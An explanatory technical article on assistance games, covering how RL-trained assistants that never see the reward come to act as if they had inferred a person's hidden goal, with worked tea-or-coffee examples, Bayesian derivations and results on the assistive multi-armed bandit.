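# How agents that are never shown the reward infer it from human behaviour, and whether they know their objective

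## What does it mean that an agent is never shown the reward?

Some artificial agents learn to help a person without being told that person's goal. Such an agent watches the person and acts alongside them, and after training on many tasks it behaves as though it had worked out what they wanted. This is useful because designers find it hard to specify in advance what each user will want, and people's ordinary behaviour reveals much of it. Training favours whatever earns reward, but the agent never observes the reward, so it is unclear what its objective is and whether it knows that objective. The answers depend largely on what "never shown the reward" means, and the phrase covers several different arrangements.

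Suppose a kitchen assistant has to prepare either tea or coffee. One person wants tea and the next wants coffee, but nobody tells the assistant which. It sees the counter and the person's hand reaching for the tea tin or the coffee jar.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as what is on the counter. An *action* is anything an agent can do in that state, such as filling the kettle or waiting. A *policy* is the rule, here usually a neural network, that turns what an agent has observed into an action. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, say 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that run a policy many times and adjust it so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In the kitchen, the reward for making tea depends on the person. The *reward parameter* θ stands for whatever determines that reward,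 and here its two possible values are tea and coffee.

### The assistance game

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines the general problem as an *assistance game*, in which two players, a human H and an assistant R (for "robot"), share one reward function. Each player has a set of available actions. An episode runs as follows.

1. Chance draws a starting state and a reward parameter from a distribution p(s₁, θ). The human observes θ and the assistant does not.
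2. At each step t the human picks an action with probabilities π_H(a | s_t, θ). The assistant picks one with probabilities π_R(a | h_t), where h_t is the *history*: the states so far and everything both players have done.
3. Both players receive the reward R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ), and the environment moves to its next state.

The two policies together have an expected return,

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)R_T ],

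where R_t is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The average runs over the draws of θ as well as over the players' choices, so a policy that serves tea drinkers perfectly and coffee drinkers badly gets a middling score. For a given human policy, the assistant policy with the highest J is the *best response*.

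Only the human's policy depends on the reward parameter θ, so the assistant can learn about θ by watching the human. The definition does not specify how the human behaves.

### A standard model of noisy choice

People usually reach for what they want, and sometimes they don't. The most common way to put this into a formula is the *Boltzmann model*, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply to everything from demonstrations to switching a robot off. For single actions it reads

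π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)).

Q(s, a; θ) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions. β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, their probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

Suppose reaching for the right container is worth 1 and reaching for the wrong one 0. With β = 2, the person reaches correctly with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If tea and coffee were equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule one reach for the tin raises the probability of tea to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. These updated probabilities are the *posterior*.

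*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from two conditions. Better actions must get higher probability, and the ratio between the probabilities of two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of which other actions are available. Let ψ(d) be the ratio when the difference is d. With three actions, the first-to-second ratio times the second-to-third ratio equals the first-to-third ratio, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials. Pitis proposes the conditions as rules for designing agents, so the derivation is not evidence that people follow them.

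These conditions can fail even in simple choices. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally has a one-half chance of choosing each. If we add a second, identical tin of tea, the formula gives each container a one-third chance, so the chance of choosing tea rises to two thirds even though the person's taste hasn't changed. Pitis accepts that the second condition breaks down for similar or correlated actions.

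Other criticisms concern what the noise represents. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that standard methods treat β as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of a person's feedback. A single number can't represent someone who errs in the same direction every time. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the model also doesn't account for learning or exploration, because it describes a person who fails to optimise the true reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions random-utility models, in which the person maximises a randomly disturbed version of their values, as an equally intuitive alternative, but argues for richer models of bounded rationality.

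Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in a game based on Minecraft and tested how well various programs predicted their moves. A program trained by reinforcement learning to approximate Boltzmann choice had a cross-entropy of 12.23 on people building alone (lower is better), while a program that imitated recorded human play scored 1.89. The Boltzmann-like program also built much faster than people did, finishing 79 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for the human subjects. This is stronger evidence against one approximation in one game than against the Boltzmann formula itself, but it suggests that an assistant trained on simulated people may misunderstand real ones.

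### What the assistant faces

Once the human's policy π_H is fixed, only the agent has decisions to make, and the person becomes part of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with proving that finding a best response is then the same task as solving a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker sees only part of the state and gets clues about the rest. The hidden part includes θ, and the clues are the person's actions.

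In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe the situation as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one for each possible goal, all with the same states. The assistant faces one of them, chosen at random, without being told which. The goal stays fixed for the whole episode while evidence about it accumulates, so the assistant's policy has to depend on the history. For example, the current state of the counter may not show that the person reached for the tea tin a minute ago.

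The kitchen example illustrates the value of a history. Suppose the person and the assistant take turns, the person goes first, and each reach is independently right with probability 0.88. The assistant makes one drink. On average, it earns 0.5 if it ignores the person and 0.88 if it makes whatever the person first reached for. If it waits for three reaches and follows the majority, it makes the right drink 96 percent of the time, but two steps later, so it earns 0.96γ² on average. This is 0.94 when γ is 0.99 and 0.78 when γ is 0.9, so waiting is better than acting on the first reach only with the higher γ. The return J already includes this trade-off, without a separate bonus for learning about θ.

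How much an action reveals depends on the human's whole policy, π_H, because π_H supplies the likelihoods used to form any belief about θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games. For example, if someone always moves the coffee jar aside to get the tea, reaching for the coffee jar is evidence that they want tea.

Even if the person's hidden goal never changes, working out how to help can be hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for it, even when the outcome of every action is certain. Their proof relies on a person whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and they say that realistic cases should be easier.

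*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a second theorem, that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's posterior over θ. An ideal assistant could therefore discard the rest of the history without doing any worse. The theorem does not establish whether a trained network holds anything like a posterior.

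### Input, deployment and training

In the definition above, both players "receive" the reward only in the sense that it counts towards their joint score. It does not enter the history, so the assistant's policy cannot respond to it.

Saying that an assistant is never shown the reward can mean that the reward is not an input to its policy, that no reward is available once people are using the system, or that the reward was not used in training. The first two are true of assistants trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, but the third is false.

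*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes an assistant trained on reward that it never observes. The task uses a slot machine with four arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability; θ is the list of those four probabilities. At each step, a *simulated human*, the program that plays the person's part during training, asks for an arm, and the assistant decides which arm to pull. Of the two, only the simulated human observes the payout. The assistant is a recurrent network, meaning one that carries memory from step to step, and its only inputs are the arm it pulled last and the arm the human has just asked for. However, the training program drew every θ, generated every payout, and used the payouts to adjust the network's weights over 100 rounds of 5,000 games each.

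In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two networks together to collect fruit on a grid, and told only one of them, the "principal", whether lemons or plums counted. The networks received rewards and weight updates only at the end of each task, so during a task the other network, the assistant, could learn which fruit mattered only from the principal's movements. After training, real people took the principal's place and nobody supplied a reward function.

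In the house-building game, θ is the plan of the finished house. Laidlaw and colleagues used a new plan for each training episode and rewarded blocks that brought the building closer to it. Their best system also trained part of its network to predict the plan, with θ as the target. Training therefore used the plan in two ways, although the assistant still plays without seeing it.

Training used the rewards of many simulated people, not the reward of the person the assistant later serves, whose θ may be a value that no simulation ever drew. So "never shown the reward" is a fair description of the assistant's dealings with that user, but not of how its weights were trained. The method also requires the designers to be able to compute R for every θ they sample. If nobody can specify what a satisfied user would look like, even in simulation, there is nothing to train on.

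Two other lines of work show that the combination is a choice. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learning agent never observes the shared reward, even while it learns. It commits to a policy, watches how its partner responds, and tries again. Because the agent has no reward to learn from, someone has to design the inference. The algorithm works out which reward functions would make the partner's responses optimal or, for an imperfect partner, applies a Bayesian method. In the simulated systems, the training reward shapes the inference, so nobody has to program it (the next section explains how).

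Hiding the parameter θ is a separate design decision from hiding the reward. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant never observes θ but sees the reward after every round. Because θ can change between rounds, a past reward does not determine the current preference, and without θ the assistant cannot calculate what reward another action would have produced.

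### The contrast with inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, an older method, also starts from behaviour without a given reward. It takes a record of what someone did and returns a reward function that the behaviour would maximise, or nearly maximise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell described it on the podcast AXRP as planning run backwards, since planning takes a reward function and produces actions.

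The main difference is the output. A reward function can be printed, disputed or handed to another machine by an engineer. The trained kitchen assistant outputs an action, such as "fill the kettle", and no part of it needs to hold an estimate of θ that anyone could read off. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the slot-machine paper by its first author, says that the aim of assistance games was a policy that properly assisted the human, rather than a correct reward and a separate policy to optimise it.

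The reward that an agent infers from a person's behaviour is also the person's own. A person's morning behaviour reveals a desire for coffee, but a machine that simply adopted the inferred reward function would try to drink coffee itself. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, "we don't want the robot to want coffee". In an assistance game, the reward is for the person getting coffee, whoever makes it, so the assistant may do things that the person never demonstrated.

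The two approaches overlap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a game in which the human first demonstrates a task as an expert would alone, and the assistant then acts without supervision. The assistant's best response to that human is to use inverse reinforcement learning and then plan. This strategy is generally not part of the best pair of policies for the human and the assistant, because a person who knows that the assistant is watching can do better by teaching.

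### Where the framework came from

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues first posed the problem in a conference paper, also titled *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state is the person's goal. Fern and Tadepalli named the model a "hidden-goal MDP" in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. The 2014 article developed it at length, and its examples of hidden goals are the dish someone means to cook and the folder someone is looking for on a computer. In this model, the person's policy need not be optimal in any sense, but it is a fixed part of the environment.

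In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player and called the framework *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. In their version the human's policy can also be chosen, which gives the human a reason to teach. Most of the simulated training described above returns to a fixed human policy, as in Fern's model. The exception is Woodward and colleagues, who trained both players. The name "assistance game" now covers both versions. The framework never became the usual way to build assistants. By 2022, as the slot-machine paper's first author recalls, the default was to train a reward model on human preferences and then optimise a network against it, with no human acting alongside.

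## How can reinforcement learning produce inference about a reward the policy cannot see?

Training scores an assistant across many people who want different things. People with different goals can produce the same history, so the score of an action after that history is an average over their goals, weighted by how often each goal occurs with that history. Bayes' rule gives the same weights. The policy with the highest average score therefore acts as though it had calculated a posterior over goals, whether or not anything inside it does so.

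### From average return to posterior

Suppose the assistant observes a history h and then acts once, for a reward R(h, a; θ). Let P(θ) be the share of training episodes with reward parameter θ, and P(h | θ) the probability that a person with that θ produces h. The expected return is

J = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_h P(h | θ) Σ_a π_R(a | h) R(h, a; θ).

The assistant's policy π_R(a | h) does not contain θ, so we can move the sum over θ to the inside:

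J = Σ_h Σ_a π_R(a | h) [ Σ_θ P(θ) P(h | θ) R(h, a; θ) ].

By Bayes' rule, P(θ) P(h | θ) equals P(h) P(θ | h). Substituting this gives

J = Σ_h P(h) Σ_a π_R(a | h) [ Σ_θ P(θ | h) R(h, a; θ) ].

The bracket is now the expected reward of action a under the posterior. J has a separate term for each history, and the assistant can change what it does after one history without affecting the other terms. J is therefore highest when the policy picks an action with the highest expected reward under the posterior after every history that can occur.

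With several decisions, the history also contains the assistant's own earlier actions. These reveal nothing about θ, because the assistant chose them without seeing it, and their probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, prove this for any agent that must work out which task it faces. In an assistance game, what remains is

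P(θ | h_t) ∝ P(θ | s₁) · π_H(a₁^H | s₁, θ) · … · π_H(a_{t−1}^H | s_{t−1}, θ),

one factor for each thing the person did. The best policy then follows by working backwards. At the last step the argument above applies unchanged. At each earlier step, the value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of continuing as well as possible, including the use of whatever the person does next.

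The derivation requires only that the person's policy stay fixed, so it holds even if the person is clumsy or biased. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* likewise states that the posterior is a sufficient summary of the assistant's evidence for any given human policy.

### An assistant that may abstain

Suppose that the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee and reaches for the drink they want 80 percent of the time, independently at each reach. The assistant watches and then decides once. It earns 1 for serving the right drink, −5 for the wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

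After one reach for tea, the probability of tea is 0.8. Serving tea has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, so the assistant should abstain. After two reaches for tea, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 16/17, and the expected reward of serving it is 16/17 − 5/17, or about 0.65.

| Reaches observed | Probability of tea | Value of serving tea | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
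| tea | 0.80 | −0.20 | abstain |
| tea, tea | 0.94 | 0.65 | serve tea |
| tea, coffee | 0.50 | −2.00 | abstain |
| tea, tea, coffee | 0.80 | −0.20 | abstain |
| tea, tea, tea, coffee | 0.94 | 0.65 | serve tea |

An assistant that always sees two reaches serves the right drink in 64 percent of episodes and the wrong one in 4 percent, and abstains in the rest. Its average reward is 0.64 − 0.20 = 0.44.

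A much simpler policy, which uses no probabilities, makes the same decisions as the Bayesian calculation after every possible history. It serves the drink that leads by at least two reaches and otherwise abstains. Each reach for tea multiplies the odds of tea by four and each reach for coffee divides them by four, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Serving a drink is better than abstaining when the odds in its favour are better than five to one, which takes a lead of two. The required lead depends on the prior, the person's reliability and the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong drink were 3 instead of 5, for example, a lead of one would be enough.

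### How training finds such a policy

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out a general training procedure. Applied to the kitchen, it repeats four steps.

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw a value of θ and give it to the simulated human.
3. Run the episode. The assistant sees the reaches and chooses an action, at first almost at random, and the training program uses θ to compute the reward.
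4. Adjust the weights so that actions that paid off become more likely after similar histories.

Ortega and colleagues describe a version in which the network learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action. It then picks actions with the Boltzmann formula, and β rises during training so that its choices become less random. They note that other reinforcement learning methods also work.

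Nobody has to program Bayes' rule, because the sampled episodes already contain the right proportions. Out of 10,000 episodes with two reaches each, about 3,400 have two reaches for tea. The person wants tea in 3,200 of those and coffee in 200. Serving tea in all of them earns 3,200 − 1,000 = 2,200, or 0.65 per episode, the same value calculated from the posterior. Ortega and colleagues describe such samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". The network only has to fit average payoffs, after which it can respond to a new person without further changes to its weights.

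The policy needs some record of the past. A network that sees only the latest reach can't distinguish tea followed by tea from coffee followed by tea. The latest reach alone gives a probability of 0.8, so such a network does best by abstaining every time, which earns 0, while a network that remembers both reaches earns 0.44. A network without memory would do as well as one with memory if the environment kept the record, for instance if every container the person touched stayed on the counter.

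The memory must be reset between episodes because each episode brings a new person, and evidence about the last one would mislead. It must also be large enough to hold the evidence from the current episode. Keeping only a count of the reaches for tea makes this easier, because ten reaches can form 1,024 different sequences but give only eleven different counts. Ortega and colleagues point out that without regularities like this, the number of cases a network must learn to handle grows exponentially with episode length.

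### The prior and the likelihood come from the simulator

In this procedure, the training distribution over θ acts as the assistant's prior, and the simulated human's behaviour acts as its likelihood. The trained policy keeps both when real people start using it, even if they don't fit those people.

Suppose 90 percent of the simulated people wanted tea. The best policy in training would then serve tea before seeing any reach, since 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and would serve coffee only after three reaches for coffee in a row.

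A mistaken likelihood can do more damage. Suppose the people in training reach correctly 80 percent of the time, but the real user does so only 60 percent of the time. The assistant still serves after two matching reaches, so it is right in 36 percent of episodes and wrong in 16 percent. Its average reward is 0.36 − 5 × 0.16 = −0.44, which is worse than if it always abstained.

Some users may have a θ that training never included. If someone who wants cocoa reaches for the tea and coffee at random, the two reaches match half the time, and the assistant then serves a drink the person doesn't want. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. Agents trained this way act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the relevant probabilities, and they consider only the average reward, not how widely it varies. The researchers changed both tendencies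 by changing the training. For example, they gave an agent the outputs of several separately trained models, whose disagreement can indicate that a situation is new.

### Meta-reinforcement learning

The method comes from *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. An influential example is *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which trained a recurrent network on blocks of several episodes. Each block used a single randomly drawn task. At each step the network received the new state, its last action, the last reward and a flag showing whether the episode had ended. Its memory carried over between episodes within a block and was reset before the next block.

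Training maximised the total reward over a block, so exploring early could lead to more reward later. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes changes in the network's weights as slow learning and changes in its activity as fast adaptation.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines whose arms had unknown payout probabilities. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random play. The Gittins index, a hand-designed method that is optimal when play continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less, collected 82.8.

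Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks more directly with the best policy on 14 small tasks for which they could calculate it. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed slot machines. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the calculated policies, and networks that started from different random weights ended up behaving almost identically.

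Agents of this kind usually observe their past rewards. Humplik and colleagues derive a posterior over possible tasks in which each observed reward contributes a factor, its probability under each task. In an assistance game, such as the slot-machine task of Chan and colleagues, these factors come from the person's actions instead.

Ortega and colleagues say that the reward has to be passed to the agent separately if the agent's actions and observations don't determine it. That is necessary for an agent meant to learn from its rewards, but the derivation above never uses the reward as an input. Leaving it out can lower the best achievable return, because the assistant can't check a guess against the reward. The best policy still depends on the posterior given what the assistant observes.

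### Is it surprising that a fixed network learns?

Researchers disagree about how much such results show. A group at DeepMind found that recurrent networks trained on families of related tasks kept improving on a new task after their weights were frozen. The group described this as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. Some people who work on AI safety took it as evidence that training tends to produce further optimising processes that nobody designed.

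Critics replied that elementary theory predicts the result, because the best policy for an unfamiliar slot machine has to use past payouts. Any training method that finds a nearly optimal policy will therefore find one that adapts. On this view, "learning" and "conditioning on observations" describe the same behaviour. Defenders answered that experienced machine learning researchers had presented the finding as new. They also noted that the inner learning process can differ markedly from the one that trained the weights. For instance, the frozen networks learned faster when payoffs became less stable.

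The derivation supports the critics on behaviour. A successfully trained assistant in the kitchen must adapt to each person, but it can do so by comparing two counts. So adaptation alone is very weak evidence that a network searches through plans or pursues a goal of its own.

Ortega and colleagues describe how similar learning can arise even when nobody has set up a collection of tasks. An agent with finitely many memory states that reads one endless stream of data must return to some memory state again and again. Each stretch between returns begins with the same memory, as after a reset, but the hidden state of the source may differ, as after a new draw of θ. Training on a long enough piece of the stream therefore amounts to training on many tasks, and designers can't easily control what the agent learns from them.

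### When training misses the best policy

The derivation describes the policy that maximises J, but training may not find that policy. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds it.

Training can get stuck in this way in the kitchen example. At the start, serving a random drink earns −2 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the network may first learn to stop serving. Once it hardly ever serves, it has few chances to discover that serving after two matching reaches is worth 0.65. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, found that existing methods can fail in this way when rewards are rare or exploring lowers reward at first. In one of their tasks, an agent looks for treasure hidden in tall grass. Climbing a mountain to get a view is the better strategy, but existing methods often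 never found it. To address this, they gave the agent extra reward during training for reaching unfamiliar combinations of situation and belief.

Duan and colleagues traced one of RL²'s shortfalls to its training method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected a reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, the gap disappeared, so the network could represent the better policy but reinforcement learning had not found it. The search may be even harder when θ has many possible values, such as the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game.

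One way to make the problem easier is to train part of the system to predict θ directly, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with the plan of the house. Humplik and colleagues added a separate network that predicts a description of the current task, such as the location of the goal. Training penalises this network for giving the true description a low probability, so a sufficiently flexible network learns to approximate the posterior. This is *explicit inference*, and it improved performance in their experiments. In *implicit inference*, the network trains only on reward, so any estimate of θ has to form without the true value as a training target.

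### Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour

Good performance doesn't show that a network contains a posterior, because a counting rule, a lookup table and a program that applies Bayes' rule can all serve the same drinks. In the one-round games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, for example, an assistant's policy is a table that lists a response to each human action.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that the classical theorems prove only that an optimal agent can use a posterior, and asks what an agent with low regret must have. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets about what will happen next, and the right bet in each succeeds with probability at least ½ + m. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must make the same bet. Nayebi proves that, averaged over the two histories, this agent loses at least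 2m/(1 + 2m) of the success rate it could have had.

In the kitchen example, the histories tea-tea-tea-coffee and coffee-coffee-tea-coffee both end with a reach for coffee, but the probability of tea is 16/17 after the first and 1/17 after the second. An assistant that can't tell them apart and has to bet on which drink the person will accept is right half the time on average, so it loses about 47 percent of the achievable success rate. A good assistant must therefore keep the distinctions that its tasks test, though the theorem doesn't require it to keep any others.

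Optimal behaviour also does not always reveal the probabilities an agent uses. Nayebi proves that two environments can have the same optimal bets but different outcome probabilities. For example, the abstaining assistant's rule of waiting for a lead of two is optimal for any reliability between about 69 and 83 percent, so the posterior after two matching reaches could be anything from 0.83 to 0.96.

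Nayebi shows that we can approximately recover an agent's probabilities from its choices if it has low regret on bets at many different odds. In the kitchen, we could vary the penalty for a wrong drink and show it to the assistant each time. After two matching reaches, an assistant that acts on a posterior of 16/17 should serve at any penalty below 16 and abstain at any penalty above it. The plain counting rule would fail this test, but a counting rule with a different required lead for each penalty would pass. To tell whether the network uses that rule or a stored probability, we would have to examine its internal activity.

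## Can a policy help someone who is still learning what they want?

In the examples so far, the person knows θ and only the assistant has to infer it. But people often discover what they like by trying it, and someone who has tasted neither drink may reach for the tea tin as a guess. An assistant that mistakes this guess for a preference could keep serving tea to someone who would have liked coffee better.

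Chan (2017) studied this version of the kitchen problem in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. Each morning the assistant either makes a drink or leaves the person to make one, which lowers the person's reward by 0.1. One drink gives the person a reward of 1 and the other 0, and tasting either one tells them which is which. If the person already knows, the assistant should wait one day, see what they make, and make the same drink from then on. If the person doesn't know, their first choice is random, and copying it gives an average reward of only 0.5 a day. The assistant does better to serve either drink on the first day, let the person choose on the second, and copy that choice from the third day on, which gives a reward of 1 a day.

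Chan trained a recurrent network on this game without showing it the reward, and the network learned the better plan. Another simulated person expected so little of both drinks that they stuck with whichever they tasted first. For that person, the trained network made each drink once before leaving the choice to them. A third person chose their preferred drink only 80 percent of the time, so the network watched two choices before taking over. Training on reward can therefore fit a policy to how a person learns what they want, provided the simulated human learns the same way.

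### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues developed the idea in 2019 using the slot-machine game described earlier, in which the simulated human suggests an arm, the assistant decides which arm to pull, and only the human sees the payoff. Each game has four arms and lasts 50 rounds. Every payoff is 1 or 0, and each arm's probability of paying 1 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is an early result from a small network, and it was not tested with real people.

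Neither player knows θ at the start, so the human bases each suggestion on the arms pulled so far and the rewards from them. The information hidden from the assistant therefore includes the human's memory as well as θ, and a full Bayesian treatment would need probabilities for what the human currently believes about each arm.

The score is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's payout probability and μ(a_t) is the payout probability of the arm pulled in round t, regret is the sum of μ* − μ(a_t) over all rounds. The best of four such arms has a payout probability of 0.8 on average, so someone who knew θ would collect about 40 in 50 rounds. Someone who pulled arms at random would collect 25, for a regret of 15.

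Training follows the general procedure of the previous section. The recurrent network takes its own last pull and the human's new suggestion as input and outputs a probability for each arm. Its weights are adjusted with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes actions that led to high reward more likely but limits how far one update can change the policy.

Chan and colleagues chose this method over explicit planning mainly for speed. Chan had earlier tried a planner that tracks possible hidden states and simulates possible futures. It solved the tea-or-coffee game, but in a 15-round slot-machine game it helped one of five simulated learners and made the other four do worse.

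### Following requests can stop a person from learning

The simplest way to help is to pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often. Proposition 1 of the slot-machine paper covers a person who already knows θ but sometimes slips. If this person suggests arm i with a fixed probability f_i, and the best arm with a higher probability f*, then

expected regret ≤ Σ_i (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)²,

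where the sum runs over the other arms. Suppose the person suggests the best of four arms 92.5 percent of the time and each other arm 2.5 percent. The bound is then about 1.55 times the sum of the three gaps μ* − μ_i, however long the game lasts. It stays finite because the chance that a worse arm leads the count shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For someone playing a slot machine alone, by contrast, regret has to keep growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds on at least some machines.

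Proposition 3 drops the fixed probabilities and assumes only that the person suggests the best arm most often. Pulling the arm suggested most often is then *consistent*, meaning that average regret per round falls to zero.

Proposition 4 shows that the same assistant can fail with a person who is still learning. Suppose the person knows that one arm pays 0.5 on average, but doesn't know that the other pays 1 with probability 0.6. They are *greedy*, always suggesting the arm with the best average so far, and they begin with the unfamiliar arm. With probability 0.4 it pays nothing, and they switch to the familiar one. Each arm now has one suggestion, and an assistant that breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion pulls the familiar arm. The person never sees the other arm pay out, so they never change their mind. In at least two games out of five, the pair forever earns an average of 0.1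 less per round than the better arm would pay.

The mistakes of someone who knows what they want average out over many suggestions, but a learner's early bad luck affects everything they suggest afterwards. Chan and colleagues call the learner's errors "stateful and self-reinforcing".

In Proposition 2, the assistant fixes this by reserving some rounds for trying each arm in turn, whatever the person suggests. In the other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. The reserved rounds must continue forever but become rarer. If they were rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, only ten of the first thousand would be reserved. The person's average for each arm then approaches its true value, while the reward lost to these experiments, averaged over all rounds, falls to zero. This pair is consistent whenever the person suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any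 other, as the greedy person who got stuck does.

### Why a poor strategy can be easy to assist

In *win-stay-lose-shift*, a very simple strategy, the person suggests the last arm again if it gave a reward and otherwise suggests one of the others at random. With two arms that give a reward 90% and 50% of the time, someone playing alone this way would spend a sixth of all rounds on the worse arm in the long run. They would average about 0.067 less reward per round than if they always chose the better arm, however long they play. They never settle on the better arm because a single failure makes them switch, no matter how often it succeeded before.

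An assistant that knows the rule can work out every payoff from the person's suggestions. If the assistant has just pulled arm 3 and the person suggests arm 3 again, the arm paid. If they suggest any other arm, it didn't. Each suggestion comes before the assistant's next pull, so the assistant can play exactly as if it were alone at the machine and could see the rewards. Some assistant paired with this person therefore achieves the lowest regret possible in the ordinary slot-machine problem (Proposition 5).

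To do so, the assistant has to treat each suggestion as a report on whether the last pull paid, rather than as a request. Suppose arm 3 has paid on eight of nine pulls and then fails. The person suggests arm 1, but this is not evidence for arm 1, and the assistant will probably do best to pull arm 3 again. A more sensible learner would have kept suggesting arm 3 after the failure, leaving the assistant unsure whether that pull had paid.

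The person doesn't have to be trying to play well. Chan and colleagues point out that suggesting one fixed arm after a payoff of 1 and another after a payoff of 0 would work equally well.

The result depends on payoffs that are either 0 or 1. If an arm could give a reward of any size, a choice between staying and switching could not reveal that size. The assistant must also have the right rule for interpreting the person, and it is unclear how often people follow win-stay-lose-shift. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), the behaviour of 32 people matched it in 98 percent of reversals, the points at which the rewarded option changed. However, rewards in that task were not random, so a single missing reward proved that the correct option had changed, and switching at once was the best strategy. The study doesn't show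 what people do when a good arm sometimes fails by chance.

### How much the suggestions must reveal

Proposition 6 turns the example into a general requirement. It uses *mutual information*, the average amount that one thing reveals about another, in bits. Identifying one of four equally likely arms takes two bits. If the assistant pulls a wrong arm with probability at most f, the suggestions it has seen must satisfy

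I(best arm; suggestions) ≥ (1 − f) log₂ N − 1,

where N is the number of arms. With four arms and an error rate of 10 percent, this is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits.

The proof bounds the uncertainty that can remain after the suggestions. Learning whether the assistant's choice is wrong takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, which happens at most a fraction f of the time, identifying the right arm takes at most another log₂ N bits. The suggestions must have supplied the rest of the original log₂ N bits.

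The bound is loose, because a yes-or-no question whose answer is "no" 90 percent of the time carries only 0.47 bits. Using that figure and counting only the three arms left after an error raises the requirement to about 1.37 bits. With two arms, the published bound is never above zero, so it requires nothing.

The person's suggestions also can't reveal more about the best arm than the payoffs they have seen. Someone who has never seen a payoff from arm 4 can't convey that it is good, so the assistant is partly responsible for what the person learns. An assistant that always pulls the arm it currently estimates to be best may not give the person enough experience. Chan and colleagues conclude that such an assistant can't match the slow, logarithmic growth in regret of the best solitary players.

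Related work examines what a passive observer can infer from a learner's choices. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) proved that if the learner pulls a worse arm n times on average (for n of at least 1), no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n) in estimating that arm's payout rate. A learner that quickly abandons bad arms therefore reveals little about how bad they are. For two standard algorithms that explore in a known way, the researchers could estimate the payout rates with accuracy close to this limit. They also showed that this is impossible when the learner pulls arms at random for a fixed period and then settles on the apparent winner, because its choices reveal only which arm won.

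*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves a similar limit when all we know about the learner is that its average regret falls to zero. An observer who always guesses that the learner's latest action is the best one does almost as well as the learner, but no method is guaranteed to recover the size of the rewards. In the assistive bandit, the assistant ultimately needs to know only which arm is best.

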